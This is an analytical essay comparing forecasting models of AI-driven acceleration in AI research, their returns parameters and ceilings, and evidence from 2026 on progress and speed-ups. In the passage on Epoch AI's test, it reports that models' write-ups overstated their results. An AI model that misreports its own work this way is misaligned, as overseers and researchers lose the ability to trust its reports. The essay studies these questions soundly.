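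The Forethought interviews that AI 2027 drew on offer a partial check. They imply a speed-up of about 5 for all AI progress, or 10 for software alone. With 900 times as much labour and equal weights, these speed-ups correspond to ρ values of −0.4 and −0.2 respectively, both at or below the bottom of Davidson's range. But losses from parallel work could explain the low speed-ups equally well. With a λ of 0.6 and a ρ of 0, the speed-up would be only 7.7.

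Past growth in compute and labour is evidence against the simplest form of the bottleneck. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour had grown by three or four. If ρ were −0.4 and the inputs had started with equal weights, labour would now be so scarce that doubling compute would raise output by less than 2%. Companies would also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share is not shrinking. Davidson accepted this as strong evidence against a low ρ for raw compute.

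### Do experiments have to grow with frontier models?

Davidson thought the objection much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments has probably stayed flat or fallen slightly over the past decade, while labour, adjusted for quality and duplicated work, may have grown only tenfold. At a ρ of −0.4, that would lower labour's exponent from 0.50 to 0.28, so adding researchers would still have helped. A serious bottleneck could therefore still come later, even though progress did not stall.

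Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but slower, less able researchers. He argued that if this company would progress a tenth as fast as OpenAI, it would be a strange coincidence if making researchers better stopped helping at today's level. Davidson called this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, but did not think it decisive, because today's researchers say they want more compute, while those at the imaginary company might have more than they could use.

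The type of experiment also determines whether better software relieves the bottleneck. If researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed capability level, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets them run twice as many on the same chips. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to S, and so does research output, whatever the value of ρ. The condition for acceleration becomes λ > β, which Forethought's median values easily meet. If experiments must instead keep pace with frontier models, the gain disappears, because the same efficiency improvement also increases the effective size of the training runs they have to match.

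Suppose the number of useful experiments grows as S^q, where q is 1 for experiments at a fixed capability level, 0 for experiments that must match the frontier, and between 0 and 1 for intermediate cases. When ρ is negative, experiments eventually become the limiting input, and progress keeps accelerating if λ · q exceeds β. At Forethought's medians, q has to be above 0.42, so each doubling of software must allow at least a third more useful experiments.

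*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it is still unclear whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, but small experiments may be a poor guide to what works as the frontier moves further away. Davidson, a co-author, had earlier estimated a 10–40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective training compute in under a year without new hardware.

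## Comparing the models on one scale

The models' published returns parameters are not directly comparable. GATE's 1.25 leaves out the brake, Forethought's 1.2 already includes the effect of fixed experiment compute, and the AI Futures Model has no single parameter for returns. The models can still be compared on one scale using two numbers calculated from each model's equations. The modellers did not report the results below.

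### Two exponents and their ratio

The first step is to hold research input fixed and find how much the growth rate of software falls as its level, S, rises. If raising S by 1% lowers the growth rate by b%, then b is the local difficulty exponent. In the plain Jones law, b equals β at every level of S, but in a model with a software ceiling, b rises with S.

Then find how much a 1% rise in S speeds up research by making AI researchers better or more numerous on the same chips. Call that percentage f, the feedback exponent. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers is proportional to S, f equals λ. Fixed experiment compute lowers f, and improving research taste raises it. The comparison uses the ratio of the two:

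> local returns = f / b

Progress is accelerating at a given S if the ratio is above 1 and slowing if it is below 1.

Unlike a published r, this ratio does not depend on the unit of software. Forethought's medians are 0.3 for f and 0.25 for b when software is measured in equivalent copies of an AI. One doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of copies, so measuring software by training efficiency doubles both exponents, to 0.6 and 0.5, and leaves the ratio at 1.2.

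The ratio gives the direction of change but not its strength, which depends on the difference f − b. Even a process with a ratio above 1 may take a long time to explode if researchers cannot do enough of the work in parallel, as the title of Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* indicates.

A ratio above 1 also does not guarantee that growth heads toward infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest, and that the time each pass through the feedback loop takes is a neglected parameter. If training each new AI took at least a month, for example, no more than 12 generations would fit into a year. Software could then improve faster than exponentially and still be finite at every date.

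### GATE with direct feedback added

With research spending fixed, the logarithm of GATE's software growth rate is:

> ln(growth rate) = constant − φ · ln S + ln(ln(Smax/S))

Differentiating with respect to ln S and changing the sign gives the effective difficulty exponent used earlier to describe the brake:

> b = φ + 1/ln(Smax/S)

At the default settings, b starts at 0.43.

In *GATE* itself, better software affects research only indirectly, through research spending. With a λ of 0.14 for each dollar, progress would accelerate only if that spending rose by more than 3% for every 1% rise in the software level, S. Each doubling of S would therefore have to raise research spending more than eightfold, and more than 14-fold once S had reached 100.

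To compare GATE with the other models, suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling S doubles the AI workforce. The appropriate exponent is then GATE's λ before the price adjustment, so f is 0.4. The next table shows the results with φ kept at 0.32.

| Software ceiling | Local returns at the start | Where acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ (default) | 0.93 | It never begins |
| 10⁵ | 0.98 | It never begins |
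| 10⁸ | 1.07 | S of about 370 |
| 10¹² | 1.12 | S of about 4 million |
| No ceiling | 1.25 | It never ends |

The nominal 1.25 applies only if there is no ceiling. With these exponents, progress accelerates only while software is more than 5.4 orders of magnitude below its ceiling.

An f of 0.4 leaves out both the extra value of more capable AI and the need for experiment compute. Forethought's factor of 2 for capability would double f, and its equal weighting of labour and compute would halve it, so including both would leave the table unchanged.

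A more serious problem is that GATE may count part of the slowdown twice. Epoch AI estimated 1.25 from past research, and those data would already reflect any slowdown from an approaching ceiling. If 1.25 is the local value at the start, φ should be about 0.21 instead of 0.32. Even with a ceiling of 10⁴, progress would then accelerate until software was about 50 times as efficient, peaking at only 1.2 times the initial rate. The correction should be somewhat smaller, because the ceiling was further away when the data were collected, but it could still move the starting value above 1.

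### Forethought's rule and GATE's brake

In Forethought's model, f is p, the parallel exponent after adjusting for fixed experiment compute. Since r = f/b, b equals p/r. The returns parameter r falls linearly with each doubling, so b is its starting value divided by the share of doublings left before the ceiling. At the medians, b rises from 0.25 at the start to 0.5 halfway to the ceiling, then grows without limit as the model nears the ceiling.

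Replacing this rule with GATE's brake shows how much the shape of the decline matters. The next table compares the two rules using Forethought's median values: a p of 0.3, an initial β of 0.25 and a ceiling 88 doublings away. "Pace" is the speed of software progress relative to its speed just after full automation.

| Doublings completed | Returns, Forethought's rule | Pace | Returns, GATE's brake | Pace |
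|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.11 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| 44 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 1.06 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 0.38 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 2.5 |

Acceleration ends after 15 doublings under Forethought's rule and after 59 under GATE's brake. The first 60 doublings take 13.6 years under Forethought's rule and about 13 months under GATE's brake. Total AI progress in the first year is 4.4 years' worth under Forethought's rule and about 6.5 under GATE's brake. If β were slightly lower, so that both versions started with returns of exactly 1.2, acceleration under GATE's brake would last for 66 doublings.

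GATE's forecast is therefore more pessimistic than Forethought's because of GATE's low ceiling, not its brake. The table below compares three ceilings, measured in Forethought's doublings from the point of full automation. It also includes the S-shaped curve that Ben Golub raised in his review of GATE.

| Ceiling | Doublings available | End of acceleration, Forethought's rule | End of acceleration, GATE's brake | End of acceleration, S-shaped curve |
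|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴, GATE's default | 27 | 4 | It never begins | 22 |
| 10¹², as in Davidson's framework | 80 | 13 | 51 | 75 |
| Forethought's median | 88 | 15 | 59 | 84 |

Forethought's rule ends acceleration after a fixed share of the starting distance to the ceiling, which is one sixth if r starts at 1.2. GATE's brake ends it at a fixed distance from the ceiling, about 29 doublings with these exponents. GATE's brake therefore ends acceleration sooner than Forethought's rule if the ceiling starts less than about 35 doublings away, and later if it starts farther away.

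The first row's 27 doublings are the most that GATE's ceiling would allow after full automation. GATE measures the 10⁴ from the start of 2025, so any software progress before full automation would leave fewer.

### Rising returns in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model keeps the difficulty exponent constant, at 0.315 in Lifland's December 2025 estimates. Once AI does all the research, if chips and coding labour are fixed, f equals m, the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Local returns are then 0.79 on Lifland's December estimates and 1.19 on Kokotajlo's taste estimates. The 1.19 figure is almost the same as Forethought's starting value.

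Before that point, f is lower because humans still make many of the research decisions. If human taste follows the model's distribution, f equals m multiplied by the AI's share of the company's total taste. That gives the following local returns from taste alone:

| AI's position among human researchers | Returns, Lifland's estimates | Returns, Kokotajlo's taste estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 16% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
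| Better than 50% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Better than 84% | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Better than 98% | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Better than 99.9% | 0.79 | 1.19 |

Returns rise about tenfold as AI moves through the human range, although research problems keep getting harder at the same rate. On Kokotajlo's estimates, returns pass 1 shortly after AI becomes better than 84% of researchers. They then level off and fall once taste nears its limit. Extra coding labour would raise these figures somewhat, but by less as experiment compute becomes scarce.

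This rise depends on the model averaging taste across the staff. If the best few researchers set the direction for everyone else instead, returns would stay near zero for longer and then jump when AI overtook those researchers.

### Davidson's framework and AI 2027

In Davidson's framework, local returns rise as AI takes over more research tasks. With 100 AI workers per human and the production function described earlier, a 1% increase in AI workers raises research input by 0.01% when AI does 20% of research tasks, by 0.09% at 50%, by 0.73% at 90% and by 1% at 100%. Multiplying by the default r of 1.25 gives local returns of about 0.02, 0.11, 0.91 and 1.25. These figures leave out experiment compute. They also leave out the gain from automating further tasks, which would raise returns before full automation.

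After full automation, local returns depend on the formula for the decline in r, which Davidson's summary does not give.

AI 2027 measures progress directly by how much AI speeds up research, so f is 1 by definition and b is 1/r. The implied r values of 4.0, 2.8 and 1.7 give difficulty exponents (b) of 0.25, 0.36 and 0.59. No other model here has central estimates this high for returns after full automation. In a rough calculation, Forethought found about a 20% chance, under its own model, of a software intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

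### Feedback from other sectors

All of these ratios describe software progress on a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) drops that restriction. It models an innovation network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. Automation activates this feedback and a second one, in which higher economic output pays for more research. The two can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

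A simplified version shows how this changes the threshold. Davidson's summary, now on the website of Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), calculates growth in effective compute by adding the growth rates of software, computation per dollar and spending. Suppose the capacity for AI research grows in the same way, and call its growth rate g. If the local returns are r for software and h for chip technology, software grows at rg and computation per dollar at hg. If spending grows e times as fast as research capacity, it grows at eg. The three sources together accelerate if:

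> r + h + e > 1

Software returns therefore do not have to exceed 1 on their own. Lifland's 0.79 would be enough if chip technology and spending together contributed more than 0.21. In Forethought's median case, software returns have fallen to 0.60 by the halfway point, so the other loops would have to contribute more than 0.40. Davidson's 2023 estimate of the returns to hardware research was 5, which would easily cover either shortfall and could sustain acceleration even after software reached its ceiling. But that estimate applies to chip research where AI has replaced human researchers and has enough laboratory equipment, and hardware has its own limits.

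Those limits may be far away. *GATE* caps usable computing power at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, based on the heat computers produce. The estimate combines the highest theoretical efficiency of current chip technology with 1% of the solar energy Earth receives. Based on GATE's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, reaching the cap would take almost seven quadrillion H100s.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The estimates are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, in which AI helps make more chips. Forethought thinks acceleration is even more likely when all three loops operate together.

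The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. Better chip designs help only after factories have made the new chips, and *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of a chip factory's construction to production. It also assumes that about 30% of the existing stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so old designs remain in use for several years. Feedback from other sectors therefore makes accelerating progress more likely over a decade but has little effect on forecasts of an explosion within one year, which depend mainly on the returns to software.

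### Which models let returns rise

λ/β itself does not rise in any of the models. GATE and Forethought make the local difficulty exponent grow as software nears its ceiling, and AI 2027's figures imply similar growth without such a ceiling. The exponent is constant in the AI Futures Model. None of the models makes new ideas easier to find as software improves.

Local returns can still rise if the feedback exponent grows. That happens in Davidson's framework as AI takes over more research tasks, and in the AI Futures Model as AI surpasses more human researchers. Both increases end at about full automation. After that, better taste keeps raising research output in the AI Futures Model, but each doubling of effective compute at first raises output by a constant percentage and eventually by a smaller one, so returns eventually decline.

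The table lists central or default values. GATE's starting returns include the direct feedback added above, which the published model lacks.

| Model | Starting returns | How returns change | Ceiling | How capability enters | Experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework | 1.25 at full automation, before any decline | Rise with automation, then fall near the ceiling by an unstated rule | Software efficiency of 10¹² | More tasks automated and more AI workers | Separate input that can hold back research |
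| *GATE* | 0.93 with feedback added | Fall as the brake tightens | Software efficiency of 10⁴ | Higher economic output, which pays for research | Part of research spending |
| Forethought | 1.2 | Fall in a straight line to zero | 88 doublings after full automation | Counted as extra copies of an AI | Fixed, with the same weight as labour |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (AI 2027) | About 4 | Fall to 2.8, then 1.7 | None in the formula | Progress multiplier for each milestone | Fixed, and reflected in the multipliers |
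| AI Futures Model | 0.79 (Lifland) or 1.19 (Kokotajlo) at full automation | Rise as AI passes human researchers, level off, then fall | Limit on taste, not on software | Taste multiplies the value of experiments | Limits the gain from coding labour but not from taste |

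## Checking the assumed paths against measured AI progress

Most of the starting values and ceilings in that comparison are assumptions. In late 2026 AI companies released unusually detailed data about their own progress, and some of it is evidence about which assumptions are right. Faster progress alone does not establish higher returns, so a useful test needs the growth of both software and research input over the same period, with computing power either held fixed or subtracted.

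### What could double the pace

The table lists four reasons software might start to improve twice as fast, using Forethought's median exponents of 0.3 each for labour and experiment compute.

| Cause | Change needed to double the pace | What it implies for returns |
|---|---|---|
| More research labour | 10 times as much | No change in r |
| More experiment compute | 10 times as much | No change in r |
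| Better research taste | Twice the progress per experiment | Higher returns, if taste keeps rising with software |
| A discovery that makes progress easier | θ doubles | No change in r, unless β also falls |

A chart of progress over time looks the same in all four cases.

It is even harder to measure how returns change as software improves. Over a tenfold improvement in software, GATE's brake lowers growth by only a quarter relative to a plain Jones law. If λ is 0.4, miscounting research labour by a factor of two would hide that difference. Forethought's rule lowers r by less than a tenth over the same improvement. The AI Futures Model's prediction is easier to test. Lifland's December estimates imply that, once AI directs the research, a tenfold improvement in software multiplies progress per experiment by about 1.8.

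### OpenAI's loss data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed that AI developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

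OpenAI measured 13 models on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

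The old rate is a poor baseline, though, because roughly the whole decline came from one step. At 0.022 a year, loss fell by 0.07 to 0.09 over the three to four years before the break, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. Loss then hardly moved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, differed little. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, and the recent pace is a little under three times that.

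In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI systems doing research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used the chips it had accumulated to increase scale several times in quick succession. gw presents this as the null hypothesis rather than as established fact.

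Measurement problems may also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the software that divides text into pieces for the model to predict. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, and an uncorrected series would hide some of the progress made before 2026. Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

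### How much could labour, compute or returns explain?

Loss depends on effective compute, so it reflects progress in both chips and software. If loss follows a power law, each further reduction of the same size takes more orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last, so effective compute accelerated somewhat more than the decline in loss did. To separate the contributions of chips and software to that acceleration, researchers would need to know each model's training compute and the loss that older algorithms reach with the same compute.

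Even without those figures, labour is unlikely to explain the whole break. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3, making software improve seven times as fast would take about 650 times as much research labour. The longer baseline implies a threefold acceleration, which would still take about 39 times as much. For a change in returns to explain the break, θ would have to rise threefold or sevenfold, depending on the baseline, within a few months. The catch-up account fits better because several delayed improvements in chips and algorithms could arrive together. AI may still have contributed, but the loss data cannot show how much.

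### Progress that loss does not record

Some software progress leaves loss unchanged. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that loss does not depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

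In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how common such gains are, using open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Ivanov measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds inside the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, an estimate of r based on loss would include all of a company's researchers but only about half of what they achieved.

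Broader measures of ability also changed pace at a different time. Epoch AI tested four and found that three accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, fit a single straight line. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but that ECI and a second index, MCI, did not. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a better predictor of text may gain less from reasoning at length.

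### The reported speed-up at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project based its 2026 estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up on an assessment that METR carried out inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop it. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

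If the rate of software progress really doubled, GATE's default path is wrong. Under GATE's defaults, software would be about 2.5 times as efficient in late 2026 as at the start of 2025. Growth at the original level of spending would have fallen from 70% to 47% a year, and tenfold spending would only raise it to about 65%. Doubling the original rate to 140% would take about 2,400 times the original budget, or $12 trillion a year. The other models can allow for a doubling because AI contributes directly to research in them.

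*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than expected. The evidence on the second link is weaker. Labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a limit on compute, which Davidson says rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have proposed. A bottleneck could still appear later.

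The production function from the discussion of experiment compute shows which values of ρ this rules out. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so if the other half kept its old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. With equal weights on labour and compute, a ρ of −1 is ruled out because even unlimited labour could at most double research output. If ρ is −0.4, the maximum is sixfold, so a threefold rise is possible. Ignoring losses from parallel work, that rise would take 22 times as much labour, compared with 9 times if ρ is 0. Measuring how much research labour Anthropic's AI supplied could therefore help to distinguish a ρ of −0.4 from a ρ of 0.

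On the third link, Davidson argues that AI progress also became easier, partly because of reinforcement learning, and takes this as evidence of higher returns. But a productive new technique can raise θ without changing λ/β, so easier progress doesn't necessarily mean higher returns.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, gives a reason to think that this is what happened. A late 2026 addition observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. This is a good objection to inferring AI's contribution from the trend alone. METR also saw internal evidence, but because of the redactions, readers can't judge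 whether it answers the objection.

### Can AI invent better methods?

Direct tests of research ability avoid some of these problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

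In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Both tests suggest that research judgement lagged behind engineering in mid-2026, which is also the assumption in the variant with separate "transfer" and "validity" skills. They also limit what one can conclude from TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.5 outscored human experts on fixed problems with a clear score. An AI may be good at improving a given score and still choose the wrong idea to pursue or fail to notice that its result is weak.

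Neither test supplies a value for T. A score of 15% does not mean 15% of human taste, because nobody knows how much more experiment compute GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed to match the human result. The comparison also sets a high bar for the model, because Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded and did not include people who tried other ideas in the same period and failed. Most importantly, the AI Futures Model depends on how quickly taste improves. Measuring that requires testing successive models on methods none of them has seen, and each published method works for this only until models train on it.

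Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. We cannot infer from this general improvement how fast taste in particular is rising.

Forecasters seem to agree that open-ended research is a more informative test than short tasks. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI experts and 10 "superforecasters" how likely a threefold acceleration in effective compute was before 2029. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the two groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Good scores on day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts much less.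 With so few participants, the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Experiments on the returns themselves

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that further analysis of historical data would add little, and proposed experiments instead. Companies could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group achieves, which would measure the experiment bottleneck directly. Researchers could train algorithms at several scales to see whether discoveries from small runs carry over to large ones. They could also measure how much software progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

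For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models on different combinations. Because the training text differed between models, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

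If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and data supplied about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. AI researchers may be unable to repeat the gains from data, a weakness Davidson acknowledged in Forethought's model. If they found no more gains of this kind, software growth on the same research input would fall by about two thirds, and so would r. That is an extreme case, since AI could create some new data and part of the research input went into data. The experiment is also tiny by current standards, as the largest training run at the start of GATE's simulation is five million times larger.

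No comparable result exists yet for randomised compute budgets, and the closest evidence comes from companies with few chips. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. A small company can therefore find large efficiency gains, which is evidence against a tight link between experiment compute and progress. But Magic could build on ideas published by richer laboratories, and it compared its recipe with open models, not the best closed ones.

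### Did past gains depend on growing compute?

Some algorithms help more as training runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines an algorithm's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given performance. This gain is the same at every size of training run for a scale-independent algorithm, but changes with size for a scale-dependent one. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a scale-dependent algorithm saves only 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

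In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson explains how this can inflate r. Suppose researchers discover an algorithm, their company then increases training compute a thousandfold, and someone measures the algorithm's gain at the new scale. Some of that gain would not have appeared without the extra chips, so measured software growth, and therefore r, is too high.

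Davidson proposes a correction that companies could calculate from their own data:

1. Train a small model with the 2026 algorithms, using only the compute of the 2025 model.
2. Use the scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms to find how much compute they would need to match it.
3. Divide that amount by the compute actually used.

In Davidson's example, the 2025 model used 10²⁵ operations and the full 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the full 2026 model, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. They would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match a smaller 2026 model that used 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times at fixed compute. Davidson expects companies to measure progress every few months, so compute will have grown only a little between measurements, and concludes that the bias from compute growth is small.

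The effect is not negligible even in this example. Because r depends on growth rates, it changes in proportion to the logarithms of 2.5 and 3.3, a fall of about 24%. That would take an r of 1.2 below 1. But Forethought's 1.2 already includes a reduction to nine sixteenths for fixed hardware scale, which covers much the same effect. Replacing that reduction with Davidson's smaller one would raise r from 1.2 to about 1.6. The example's numbers are invented, so neither result is an estimate, but they show that this measurement could move r to either side of 1. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurement.

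Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the dependence on compute to its limit. In their model, experiment compute (E) is the only input to software research:

> growth rate of S = constant · S^(−β) · E^λ

Adding researchers, human or AI, has no effect. The feedback exponent f is therefore zero on a fixed stock of chips, and a software intelligence explosion is impossible by assumption. In the long run software grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If training compute grows at the same rate, the length of task that AI can complete follows:

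> growth of task length = 0.454 · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of task length. If compute growth slows after about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, the model's forecast for AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The researchers tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share algorithms but differ in size. A single slope relating training compute to task length explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for inefficient use of data. This supports the link between compute and ability when algorithms stay the same, but the test doesn't cover whether experiment compute drives improvements in algorithms, the assumption that rules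 out an explosion.

In an appendix they add human labour and find that halving compute growth would then reduce the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. They mistakenly give labour a weight of 0.67, which was the weight on compute in Ho and Whitfill's work. The mistake has little effect on the result, since the reduction is about 43% with the printed weights and 47% with the weights swapped. The difference is small because staff grew much more slowly than compute. The result could be very different if AI labour grew several times as fast as chips.

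The events of 2026 informally test the compute-only model, with mixed results. Under that model, Anthropic's progress could have doubled only if its compute growth had also doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy recognises a "dramatic acceleration" only if AI, rather than compute or other inputs, plausibly caused it. Cotra judges from METR's assessment that the company has already crossed that threshold. At OpenAI, by contrast, loss barely improved during the two years when the company failed to scale up pretraining. This would be expected if pretraining algorithms depend on growing training runs, although OpenAI may also have moved its researchers to reasoning models, where progress was rapid.
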